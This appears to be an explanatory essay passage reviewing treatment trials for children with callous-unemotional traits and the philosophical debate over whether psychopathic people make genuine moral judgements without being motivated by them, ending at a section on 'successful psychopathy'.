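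Making time-out gentler doesn't seem to help. In *Fewer but Worse* (2026), 46 children aged seven to 12 were given two versions of time-out during an eight-week summer programme. Both began at ten minutes. In the standard version, misbehaving doubled the time. In the modified version, a child who complied could cut it to five minutes, and staff asked supportive questions. Children were more aggressive, less compliant and less calm in the modified version. Children with higher CU traits complied less in the standard version, so they were not easy to manage in either. But they also rated the standard version as more unpleasant, which would be surprising if punishment meant little to them. Because the modified version changed two things, the experiment can't show whether the negotiable length or the questions made behaviour worse.

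Replacing punishments with rewards has had mixed results too. Waschbusch, Willoughby and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Behavioral Treatment Modified to Fit Children with Conduct Problems*, gave 46 children four weeks of a programme that emphasised rewards and four weeks of one that balanced rewards and punishments, in varying order. On the programme's points system, the children were as disruptive or slightly more so in the reward-heavy weeks, but their parents' weekly ratings showed better behaviour in those weeks. By the end, both treatments had improved behaviour about equally. All the children had ADHD and oppositional defiant disorder (persistent anger and defiance), and some had only average CU traits, so the experiment may have missed a benefit for the most callous.

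Together, these studies support adding rewards but not abandoning consequences. Psychopathic adults kept responding to losing numbers in laboratory tasks, but those tasks may make the problem look worse than it is at home, where a parent can apply one simple rule the same way every day.

### Lessons in other people's feelings

If callous children do harm because other people's distress has little effect on them, as Blair thinks, teaching them to notice and respond to it might help. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest early test, which Dadds and his colleagues published in 2012. It involved 195 children aged six to 16 with emotional and behavioural problems. Some families received parent training alone, and others also practised recognising emotions together. Among children with high CU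 traits, the extra practice led to more empathy and fewer conduct problems.

However, neither better emotion recognition nor greater affective empathy explained the fall in conduct problems. The lessons may have worked for some other reason, such as the time parents and children spent together. This weakens the trial as evidence that callous children behave badly because they can't read faces.

Dadds's team later tried to increase eye contact and emotional engagement between parents and 40 children aged three to eight, all with high CU traits. Parents became warmer, but the children's conduct problems and CU traits improved no more than in a comparison group whose parents learned to follow the child's lead in play. Fleming and colleagues think this is because such play also makes parents warmer.

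A newer trial is a little more encouraging. McMahon, Kerns and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot RCT integrating PMT and emotion coaching for children with callous-unemotional traits*, gave 43 families with a child aged three to seven either standard parent training or the same training plus emotion coaching. Conduct problems and CU traits fell in both groups. The groups did not differ on CU traits, but the few differences between them, in conduct problems, emotion recognition, parenting and how well the parents themselves were doing, favoured coaching.

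### The PCIT-CU trial

Parent–Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT) is a form of parent training in which a therapist watches a parent and child through a one-way mirror and coaches the parent through a headset. In the first phase, the parent follows the child's lead in play, describes and imitates what he does, and praises him for specific things. In the second, the parent learns to give clear instructions and use time-out predictably.

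Eva Kimonis and Georgette Fleming adapted this therapy for callous children and called the result PCIT-CU. They made three changes, each aimed at something the rival theories say is missing:

- In the play phase, therapists explain why affection matters to these children's emotional development and coach parents to show more of it.
- In the discipline phase, children can earn tokens for obedience and kindness, while time-out remains.
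- Seven further sessions teach children to recognise other people's distress and respond helpfully, through role play, stories, parents' example and rewards.

In a first trial with 23 families, Kimonis and colleagues reported large improvements in conduct problems, CU traits and empathy. Three months after treatment, 75% of the children who had finished it no longer had clinically significant conduct problems. But every family received PCIT-CU, so the trial could not show whether the additions mattered.

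Fleming and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 families in Sydney to standard PCIT (21 families) or PCIT-CU (22). The children were three to seven years old, 84% were boys, and all had serious conduct problems and raised CU traits. The PCIT-CU families had 21 weekly sessions. The standard PCIT families had 14, followed by seven phone calls that averaged 14 minutes.

Conduct problems and CU traits fell in both groups during treatment, and neither group did reliably better than the other. The most likely reason is that standard PCIT already has a phase for building the relationship, so both treatments encouraged warmth, one more than the other. The children were also young, and earlier studies suggest that CU traits hinder treatment less when it begins early. The trial had no untreated group, and families tend to seek help when things are at their worst, so some of the improvement might have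 happened without treatment.

The groups diverged only in the three months after treatment, when children in the standard group lost some of their gains and children in the PCIT-CU group kept theirs. On three measures of conduct problems, the difference over those months was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The table shows the difference between the groups in each period. Positive numbers mean the PCIT-CU group did better.

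| Measure | During treatment | Three-month follow-up | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of behaviours parents found a problem | −0.34 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Aggression | −0.35 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking combined | −0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| CU traits | −0.21 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Affective empathy | −0.35 | 0.22 | −0.13 |

Only the 0.73 was statistically significant. It comes from a scale that partly reflects how much bad behaviour parents will tolerate, so PCIT-CU may have changed parents' patience or their view of the child as well as the child's behaviour. The standard group had improved slightly more on every measure during treatment, though not reliably. Much of PCIT-CU's apparent advantage at follow-up comes from the standard group losing that lead. Over the whole study, aggression improved by almost the same amount in both groups.

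If the difference is real, it might come from the tokens. Suppose a boy pushes another child over and takes his toy, which he gets to enjoy before the time-out comes. Fleming and colleagues draw on a theory that callous children attend to whether an outcome is good overall and overlook details such as the other child's tears. On this theory, the boy learns mainly that pushing gets him toys, and time-out alone does little to change that. Tokens at least give him a competing reason to behave.

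Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. Families in the PCIT-CU group had seven more hours of in-person coaching, and their coaching had ended more recently at follow-up. The standard group also began with higher CU traits and lower empathy. The researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments are imperfect in a sample of 43. A longer trial with equal amounts of coaching would be needed to show that warmth, tokens or emotion lessons made the difference.

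### Calm and anxious children

The additions in PCIT-CU target the problems researchers attribute to the calm, primary variant. Karpman thought a therapist had practically nothing to work with in such people and expected the anxious, secondary variant to respond better.

The results from the 45 families who received PCIT-CU across the two trials are more encouraging for calm children. The 17 children with clinically high anxiety improved faster during treatment, but three months later their defiance and temper had returned to clinical or borderline levels, while the 28 calmer children had kept their gains. Aggression stayed down in both groups. One possible reason for the relapse is that the emotion lessons teach parents to attend to a child's feelings, so an anxious child with frequent outbursts may get attention for them.

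CU traits fell at about the same rate in both groups. Of the children who completed treatment, 58% of the calm ones and 36% of the anxious ones were below the questionnaire's clinical cut-off at follow-up. These figures overstate the treatment's effect because, if scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of all the children were already below the cut-off at the start. Affective empathy did not reliably improve in either group, despite the gains in the first trial. The results are a reason for future trials to report the variants separately, but they cannot guide treatment, because there were so few anxious children and no record of whether any of them had suffered trauma.

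### Improving, catching up and becoming less callous

Treatment can improve callous children's behaviour without making it as good as other children's or making them less callous. Perlstein, Fair and colleagues (2023) examined these outcomes separately in *Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous‐unemotional traits*, which pooled 60 studies with 9,405 participants, whose average age was ten.

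| Outcome | Estimate (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in behaviour problems, children with CU traits | 1.08 | 0.45 to 1.72 |
| Fall in behaviour problems, children without CU traits | 1.01 | 0.38 to 1.64 |
| Extra behaviour problems of children with CU traits, before treatment | 1.18 | 0.57 to 1.80 |
| Extra behaviour problems of children with CU traits, after treatment | 0.73 | 0.43 to 1.04 |
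| Fall in CU traits, all treatments | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Fall in CU traits, treatments that worked on parenting | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |

Callous children improve with treatment about as much as other children with behaviour problems. This is good evidence against the old pessimism, although results varied a lot between studies, few of which were randomised trials.

Children with CU traits still have worse problems than other children after treatment, mostly because they start out worse, but that may not be the whole explanation. Hawes, Dadds and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting the treatment of conduct problems in children with callous-unemotional traits*, followed 95 children aged three to nine and found that those with higher CU traits had more severe oppositional defiant disorder six months later, after allowing for how severe it was before treatment. The CU scores drew on ratings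 from mothers, fathers and teachers, and autistic traits did not explain the result. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because children with severe problems usually have more room to improve. If callous children start out worse and improve only as much as the others, they may still be doing less well than equally difficult children without CU traits.

Treatment hardly changes the traits themselves. Across all treatments, the average fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Treatments that worked on parenting lowered the traits by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the Sydney trial, where the standard deviation was about ten, that would be two points on a 72-point scale. Some children may change more than the average. In *Stability and malleability of callous-unemotional traits during treatment for childhood conduct problems*, Hawes and Dadds expected boys' CU scores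 to stay stable through parent training, but some boys' scores dropped.

Perlstein and colleagues also found larger falls in the better-quality studies (0.26), which suggests that the apparent benefit isn't due only to weak research. But falls were reliable when parents did the rating (0.16), and parents who have spent months in treatment may report improvement because they hope it worked.

Much less is known about teenagers. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, a 2024 review, notes that most research has involved children under 12 and that the few studies of adolescents often have weak designs. In one randomised trial that Kimonis and colleagues cite, an intensive programme called Multisystemic Therapy worked no better than usual services for adolescents with high CU traits.

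### Concern or compliance

Suppose the parents of the boy with the cupboard start giving him a token each time he is kind to his brother. Within a month, the boy has stopped shutting his brother in the dark, and he fetches a torch when the lights go out. His brother is much better off. But the boy may be doing this only for the tokens, as a more acceptable way to get the tablet.

Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen suspect that something like this is common. They describe these children as motivated mainly by self-interest, and think this is why rewards influence the children when reprimands don't. If they are right, a programme can succeed by rewarding kindness.

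The Sydney results look more like better compliance than greater concern for others. Three months after treatment, parents' ratings showed a reliable fall in the number of problem behaviours for 70% of the children who had completed either programme. Only 28% showed a reliable fall in CU traits, and 13% a reliable gain in affective empathy.

The measures are too poor to settle the matter, however. A mother whose son has stopped hitting people may rate him as more caring for that reason alone, which would exaggerate the fall in CU traits. The empathy questionnaire may record mainly how easily a child gets upset when others are upset, so it could miss a boy who has begun to care but stays calm. Fleming and colleagues call for better measures of both CU traits and empathy.

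Follow-up after treatment isn't a clear test of whether children have come to care about others, either. Children who stay kind for three months might have come to care, but their parents may still be giving them tokens, or at least praise. Observing a child with his parents has a similar problem, because he knows they are watching.

A better test would remove every reward except the other person's relief. Researchers could let a child play with a toy he badly wants while a child he doesn't know, in the next room, seems upset and needs help. No adult would be present, nobody would have mentioned kindness, and helping would mean giving up the toy. The situation should differ from those in the lessons, so that the child can't repeat a rehearsed response. If treated children helped more often than similar children who had only been rewarded for obedience, and still did so a year after the rewards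 stopped, the difference would be hard to explain as compliance.

Even this test could mislead, because a child might help out of habit or because he suspects a hidden camera. Habit is harder to rule out, but parents may not mind it, since they teach considerate children partly through habit too. A boy who comforts his brother without thinking about tokens might also start to enjoy being someone his brother runs to. Compliance could turn into concern in this way, and the small falls in CU traits after parent training are consistent with that. But no trial has yet shown that rewards produce this change in callous children.

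## Whether they judge acts wrong without being moved

The boy with the cupboard says it was wrong to frighten his brother, but it is less clear that he believes it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong yet have no inclination to avoid it. Many of them treat psychopathic people as the best real-life test of this.

### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

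Suppose two friends argue about charity until one agrees that they both ought to give, but she then turns out to have no inclination to give even the smallest amount. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues use an example like this in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* to show why her friend might doubt that she was really convinced. Motivational internalism generalises this doubt into the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong necessarily has at least some motivation not to do it.

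Joshua May explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) that self-interest, among other things, can override the motivation that internalists tie to moral judgment. A thief who feels slightly reluctant but steals anyway is therefore not a counterexample to internalism.

Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. One of them, the American philosopher David Brink, appeals to the amoralist, a person who knows what morality requires and does not care. If such a person is even possible, simple internalism is false. Externalists can still say that most people act on their moral judgements because they have a separate desire to be kind or to do the right thing, which the amoralist lacks.

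The philosopher Michael Smith defends a conditional form of internalism, according to which someone who judges an act wrong will have some motivation not to do it if she is practically rational. This means roughly that her desires are in line with what she thinks she has reason to do. A severely depressed man who knows he ought to visit his mother but has no desire to go is not a counterexample to this view, because depression has disrupted his practical reason.

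The dispute affects what a moral judgement could be. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If they are right, and moral judgements always motivate, then moral judgements can't be ordinary beliefs and must be more like desires. If externalism is right, and moral judgements needn't motivate, they can be ordinary beliefs.

### The argument from psychopathy

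The argument against internalism has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some psychopathic people sincerely judge that it is wrong to hurt others.
2. These people have no motivation at all to avoid hurting others.
3. So a person can judge an act wrong without having any motivation to avoid it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one such person would be enough to refute internalism, because internalism is a claim about what must always be true. To work against Smith's view, the argument also needs the premise that this person is practically rational. Most of the research compares group averages, so it bears on these premises only indirectly.

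Shaun Nichols, an American philosopher, tested whether ordinary people would accept the first premise. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but "just doesn't care if he does things that are wrong". When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is wrong, 85% said yes.

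Björnsson and colleagues repeated the survey word for word with 93 people online, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American students, 50% did. They point out that the story doesn't rule out John feeling slightly reluctant, and that understanding a moral rule may be different from believing it. When they wrote more detailed stories about people with no motivation at all, the answers suggested that most participants held a broadly internalist view of moral belief. Surveys like these can show how people use the word "wrong", but not whether anyone like John exists.

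### Telling moral rules from conventions

Researchers often test moral understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if somebody in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three say talking in class would be all right if the teacher permitted it, but hitting would not. They treat the rule against hitting as moral and the rule against talking as a convention. Children also tend to see moral violations as more serious, and to explain why they are wrong by citing the harm to the victim.

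Blair expected psychopathic people to do badly on this test. If other people's distress means little to them, a rule that prevents distress should seem no different from any other rule. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that in 1995 Blair gave the test to patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". They had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart.

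However, these patients tended to make the mistake of saying that breaking a convention, such as by wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, was wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Someone who sees every rule as a mere convention should make the opposite mistake and say that hitting is fine once the teacher allows it. Blair thought the patients were trying to look reformed to improve their chances of release. Levy notes that the same answers could mean that psychopathic people regard all rules as moral.

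Psychopathic participants' reasons support Blair's account better than their verdicts do. *The Selves and the Shoemaker* (Finlay, 2011) describes how they often justified their answers simply by citing "the rules". A patient who wanted to look reformed would have made a better impression by talking about the victim's pain, so those who didn't mention it may not have thought of it. But Blair's sample was small, and the scenarios were written for children.

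In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners which transgressions on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The researchers told them that exactly half would be, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, and the researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

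Levy objects that this changed the question. Blair had asked patients for their own view, whereas the prisoners in effect had to predict what most people would say. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community condemns without condemning them himself. The task was also easier because the prisoners knew how many acts were in each group. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the differences in their performance, as one would expect if they were working out other people's opinions.

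Aharoni's null result also concerns only the total score. Prisoners who scored higher on the affective facet, the one closest to callousness, did somewhat worse on the task, so the experiment is weaker evidence against Blair's idea than the null result alone suggests. It is good evidence that psychopathic prisoners generally know which acts other people consider morally wrong, but weak evidence about what they think themselves.

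Failing the test also wouldn't prove that someone can't make moral judgements. Levy points out that a rule often meets some of the test's criteria but not others. A boxer can permit his opponent to punch him, though rules against punching people are clearly moral. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour with a parked car. Some religious people believe that moral rules depend on God's authority, and they are not amoralists.

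### Killing one person to save several

Other researchers use dilemmas in which the only way to save several people is to kill one. In one example, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it towards a single person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable than pushing the man, although both kill one person and save five. Psychologists call harms like the push "personal" and harms like the switch "impersonal". If people judge the push to be worse because it feels worse, those with little feeling for others should object to it less.

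For *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not reliably in the psychopathic one, so these men seem to have had unusually weak emotional reactions. Yet all three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and they did not differ reliably in how often they accepted either. They also gave similar answers about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal.

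The study's title claims more than its results can support. A comparison of 14 psychopathic men with 35 healthy men would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. On four of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men accepted it more often by 20 to 40%. The paper also reports that everyone in the psychopathic group scored at least 26 on the PCL-R, which is impossible if the group's average was 27.1 and its standard deviation 8.6, as reported.

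Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010), in *Moral identity in psychopathy*, tested a larger sample, 214 visitors to a research website. They rewrote the dilemmas so that the personal and impersonal versions matched as closely as possible. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a parent can silence a crying baby by smothering it (the personal version) or by turning on a noisy furnace that will overheat its room (the impersonal version). People with more psychopathic traits were somewhat more likely to approve of the killing in both versions (standardised coefficient 0.27 overall). But the participants were members of the public who rated their own traits, and few are likely to have been psychopathic.

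The two studies also used different questions. Cima and colleagues asked participants whether they would do the act, while Glenn and colleagues asked whether doing it was morally appropriate. This difference is crucial to the argument against internalism, because the amoralist is supposed to answer the two questions differently. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this pattern in 102 students, whose psychopathic traits were linked to what they said they would do but not to what they judged acceptable. This fits the first premise well but conflicts with both of the other studies, since Cima and colleagues found no difference in what people would do, and Glenn and colleagues found one in what they judged appropriate.

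Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. More psychopathic people were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several (a correlation of 0.16). They also gave slightly less developed reasons for their decisions on tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (0.10). A typical question is whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The two correlations account for less than 3% and about 1% of the variation. The larger one is doubtful evidence of a moral failing, since utilitarians think it is right to save more lives.

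Small average differences in moral judgement may hide larger ones for particular traits or kinds of act. In *Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of 60 offenders, different facets of the PCL-R influenced moral decisions in opposite directions, so total scores could show no effect while callousness in particular had one. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles rather than judgements about causing distress. This would explain why Marsh and Cardinale, who asked about frightening remarks, found that people with more psychopathic traits judged them more leniently.

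Less is known about young people. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with strong psychopathic traits differ from their peers on a wider range of moral questions than adults with such traits do. Their moral reasoning may mature later, or they may learn to give the expected answers. If they learn the answers, tests on adults make their moral judgement look more normal than it is.

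### Whether they mean what they say

The evidence so far suggests that many psychopathic people can say which acts are wrong about as well as anyone else. Internalists can accept this and still reject the first premise. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas". Someone who says "stealing is wrong" in this way means only that people call stealing wrong. Smith gives a similar account of amoralists, and thinks that psychopathic people do not really make moral judgements, or at least not as others do.

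In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, Denham (2011) draws a comparison with people who, because of brain damage, can see a picture's lines and colours but not what it shows. Such a person could in principle use a rule book to work out from the positions of the lines that the picture shows a bowl of fruit. He would often be right, but he still wouldn't see the fruit. Denham uses the comparison to defend a form of internalism, drawn from the philosopher Iris Murdoch, on which grasping that an act is cruel involves responding to the person it hurts.

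This reply may assume what it should prove. If the only reason to doubt a man's sincerity is that he isn't moved, then the internalist has simply refused to count any amoralist as sincere. Finlay comes close to this in concluding that psychopathic people defer to other people's standards in their judgements, partly on the grounds that they cite "the rules" but give them no weight in their own decisions. An externalist would say that someone who believed in the rules but didn't care about them would behave in the same way.

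Levy avoids the problem by making a prediction that does not depend on motivation. Levy expects that psychopathic people would deny that some moral rules apply to them if they had no reason to make a good impression and researchers asked the right questions. If Levy is right, they don't believe those rules in the ordinary sense of "believe", whether or not internalism is true.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with more psychopathic traits only misunderstood society's rules, their traits should have been linked to their answers in much the same way in both groups. The results suggested that they partly misjudge what society condemns and partly hold different standards. Levy also cites research in which more psychopathic people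 attached less moral importance to harm and fairness, but nearly normal importance to loyalty, authority and purity.

These findings are a problem for the argument from psychopathy. If someone knows that society condemns an act but doesn't personally think it very wrong, his doing it without a qualm is not a counterexample to internalism. The philosophers' amoralist must agree with everyone else about what is wrong. However, the findings are average differences, mostly small, so some individuals may still agree.

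Victor Kumar, another philosopher, thinks psychopathic people have an impaired capacity for moral judgement, neither fully present nor fully absent. Kumar treats moral judgement as a natural psychological capacity with several typical features, such as seeing certain acts as seriously wrong regardless of what any authority says. A person could have some of these features and not others. Kumar calls the result "proto moral judgments", a term Sackris quotes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*. If Kumar is right, psychopathic people would be no counterexample to internalism. The idea is sensible, but Kumar's case for this impairment rests heavily on Blair's results, which later studies have only partly supported.

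### Too little feeling or faulty reasoning

Philosophers disagree about what would cause any defect in psychopathic people's moral judgement. In *Psychopathy*, Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018) distinguish sentimentalists, who hold that normal moral judgement is based on emotions, from rationalists, who hold that it depends essentially on reason. Nichols and Jesse Prinz are sentimentalists. Prinz thinks psychopathic people only seem to understand morality, because without the usual emotions they lack moral concepts or have very different ones.

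Nichols's survey about John was aimed at Smith's form of internalism, but his larger target is moral rationalism. His main argument is that psychopathic people reason well enough but feel too little for others, and their moral judgement is impaired, so reasoning alone can't be the source of normal moral judgement. Internalists could accept all of this, because if moral judgements come from feelings, we would expect them to motivate people.

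Psychopathic people are evidence against rationalism only if their moral judgement is defective even though their reasoning is sound, but they are evidence against internalism only if their moral judgement is genuine. A critic who uses the same people against both views therefore has to explain how their judgements can be defective enough for the first argument and still genuine enough for the second.

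Cima's results, if they hold up, would count against the sentimentalists, because men with flat emotional reactions answered the dilemmas much as other people did. But a sentimentalist could reply that the men had learned the usual answers from people with normal emotions, as Denham's imagined patient learned to read pictures.

Some rationalists reply that psychopathic people don't reason well. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopathic people's practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism*, also finds rationalism compatible with the evidence cited against it. The laboratory tasks in which psychopathic adults kept responding to losing numbers give this reply some support. Finlay suggests that caring about other people and caring about one's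 own future may both depend on vividly imagining how somebody will feel, so a person who does this badly could be both callous and reckless.

Callousness and recklessness don't always go together. A person can score high on Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which includes callousness, and low on Factor 2, which includes impulsivity. A patient, careful swindler is a better candidate for the rational amoralist than a man who is repeatedly arrested, but prison studies include few such swindlers.

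Zarpentine, in *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, takes seriously the possibility that some psychopathic people are rational amoralists. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling such people irrational is either false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants, a swindler who gets what he wants is not irrational. If it means indifferent to moral reasons, he is irrational by definition, and calling him so doesn't explain his indifference.

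Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists would do better to accept that psychopathic people lack feeling and argue that feelings help people respond to reasons. That would save rationalism but make it harder to tell apart from sentimentalism.

### Weak motivation and no motivation

The second premise gets less attention than the first, but it is at least as hard to support. Psychopathic people do many things that others consider wrong, which shows that other motives often outweigh any moral motivation they have, but internalism allows for that.

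The research tends to find that concern for others is reduced rather than absent. In their first study, Glenn and colleagues measured moral identity by asking 204 people how important it was to them to have qualities such as being caring and fair. People with more psychopathic traits considered these qualities much less important (standardised coefficient −0.58 for the private side of moral identity), though overlap between the questions used to measure the two probably accounts for part of this link. The average score was 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Judging by the published figures, a person whose psychopathic traits were two standard deviations above average would score about 4.6, which is still slightly towards agreeing that being a good person matters.

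Glenn and colleagues found that differences in moral judgement did not account for the weaker moral identity. They suggest that psychopathic people may know that an act is wrong but lack the motivation that comes from wanting to be a moral person. This is close to the externalist view, but it would refute internalism only if someone who sincerely judged an act wrong lacked the motivation altogether.

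An experiment could come closer to testing whether someone completely lacks the wish not to hurt people. Suppose a man repeatedly chooses between two buttons that pay him the same amount, one of which also gives a stranger a painful shock. If he has even a slight wish not to hurt people, and nothing pulls him the other way, he should always choose the harmless button. Choosing at random would suggest that he has no such wish. Choosing the harmless button would prove less, because he might be afraid of what the researchers would think. The boy with the cupboard might choose at random in a version of this test, or he might avoid frightening his brother when he had nothing to gain by frightening him, in which case he would not be an amoralist.

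### Acquired sociopathy

The philosopher Adina Roskies looked for a better counterexample among people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the frontal region in Blair's model. After the injury, some of them become less responsive to other people and behave badly, which neurologists call acquired sociopathy. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies argues that internalism either is too weak to be interesting or is false because these patients make moral judgements that do not motivate them.

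These patients have two advantages over psychopathic people as a test case. Those injured as adults had ordinary feelings when they learned what "wrong" means, so it is harder to claim they never had moral concepts. May adds in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they typically score well on Kohlberg's tests. Yet their skin responds only weakly to moral stimuli, and their own reports suggest they aren't moved.

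Internalists usually reply, as they do about psychopathy, that the patients lack moral concepts or use moral words only in inverted commas (both replies are listed in Roskies 2006). The first seems unlikely for a man who used those concepts normally until his accident. The second is possible, since someone who has lost the feeling might keep repeating verdicts he used to believe. Michael Cholbi questioned whether the patients' behaviour justifies attributing moral beliefs to them, and Roskies responded in *Patients with ventromedial frontal damage have moral beliefs*.

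The claim that they have no motivation is easier to attack. A dry palm shows that a person is not aroused, but people often act on a motive without sweating. Someone could calmly return a lost wallet because he thinks he should. The patients' misbehaviour doesn't show that they lack moral motivation either, because they may have a weak motive that a stronger one overrides.

Even if Roskies is right about their motivation, Smith's conditional internalism may survive. People with this kind of damage often make poor decisions about money, work and relationships as well as about right and wrong, so Smith can say that they judge sincerely but are no longer practically rational. Whether this is a fair reply to Roskies's dilemma depends on the evidence that they are irrational. The reply would be empty if the only reason to call them irrational were that their moral judgements don't move them. But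 these patients also seem to fail to act on their judgements about their own interests, which is independent evidence of irrationality.

### Which forms of internalism the evidence can touch

Sackris criticises philosophers for drawing large conclusions from limited data, particularly Blair's 1995 study. Nichols, Prinz, Kumar and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt all relied on it, though it was small and later work has not clearly confirmed it. According to Jurjako and colleagues, opinion has shifted as a result. Many philosophers used to assume that psychopathic people lack moral understanding, but some now think such people may be fully responsible for their actions.

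The same complaint applies to anyone who now treats Cima's 14 men as proof that psychopathic people know right from wrong and don't care. How researchers select participants also matters. Jurjako and colleagues report Larsen's worry that loose criteria let in people who aren't psychopathic, which could hide a real moral deficit. Larsen proposes stricter criteria based on moral psychology, but a study that selects people because they lack moral understanding can't then show that psychopathic people lack it.

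Better data would help with some forms of internalism and be irrelevant to others.

| Form of internalism | What would count against it | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation | One person who sincerely judges an act wrong and has no motivation to avoid it | Nobody has clearly identified such a person |
| It does so in anyone who is practically rational | One such person who is also practically rational | Many psychopathic people and frontal patients show poor practical reasoning, so they are weak test cases |
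| It does so in anyone who is psychologically normal | One such person who is also psychologically normal | Psychopathy and brain damage are irrelevant |
| Moral judgement normally functions to motivate | Evidence that it seldom motivates ordinary people | Rare exceptions make little difference |

The evidence counts most heavily against the claim that judging an act wrong gives everyone roughly the same motivation to avoid it, but internalists don't need to make that claim. It is false if psychopathic people's moral judgments are even mostly sincere, because they make nearly normal judgments despite having unusually little concern for others.

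Studying psychopathic people more closely may be unable to settle the rest. An internalist and an externalist could agree about everything the boy with the cupboard thinks, feels and does, including that he knows his brother was terrified, that he can explain why people condemn what he did, and that none of this makes him reluctant to do it again. They would still disagree about whether to call what he has a moral judgement. Björnsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the two sides mean slightly different things by the term.

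## People with psychopathic traits who pass as ordinary

Philosophers looking for a rational amoralist would be interested in a patient swindler who is never caught, but few researchers have met one. Cleckley, whose 1941 book was called *The Mask of Sanity*, expected such people to exist. Scientific American's *Psychopathic Tendencies Help Some People Succeed in Business* recounts his description of a psychopathic businessman who worked hard and seemed normal apart from his affairs, callousness and wild drinking. Psychologists now use the term "successful psychopathy" for marked psychopathic traits in a person who avoids conviction or does well in work and social life.

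After Cleckley, most researchers studied psychopathy in prisons, which hold only people who got caught. Suppose callous people are no more impulsive than anyone else, but the careful ones rarely get arrested. A psychologist who tests only prisoners will find that callous men tend to be impulsive, and may wrongly conclude that impulsiveness is part of the condition. The low-fear theory could have the same problem, since much of the evidence for it comes from prisoners.

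It is also unclear what counts as success. Persson and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, found six definitions in the literature, including high intelligence, high social status and never having had a conviction. Some of these work badly. For example, if success means not being in prison, a man becomes successful on the day of his release even if he hasn't changed. Persson and Lilienfeld prefer to treat success as a matter of degree, and to look for high social status or a lack of aggressive antisocial behaviour in people with strong psychopathic traits.

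### Three models of successful psychopathy

In 2006, the psychologists Jason Hall and Stephen Benning described three ways in which someone might have psychopathic traits and still do well.

- **A milder form.** Successful people have the same traits as psychopathic prisoners, but less of them. A slightly callous and slightly reckless woman might drive a hard bargain but never rob anyone.
- **The same traits with protective factors.** Successful people are just as psychopathic, but something else, such as self-control, intelligence or a good upbringing, keeps them out of trouble.
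- **A different mix.** Successful people are high in boldness but not in disinhibition, so they are confident and calm without being impulsive.

The models have different implications for how much successful people with psychopathic traits care about others. If they have a milder form of psychopathy, they care somewhat more than psychopathic prisoners do. If protective factors explain their success, they may care just as little but behave better. The third model implies neither, because a bold person with good self-control may be callous or kind.

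### People who answered an advertisement

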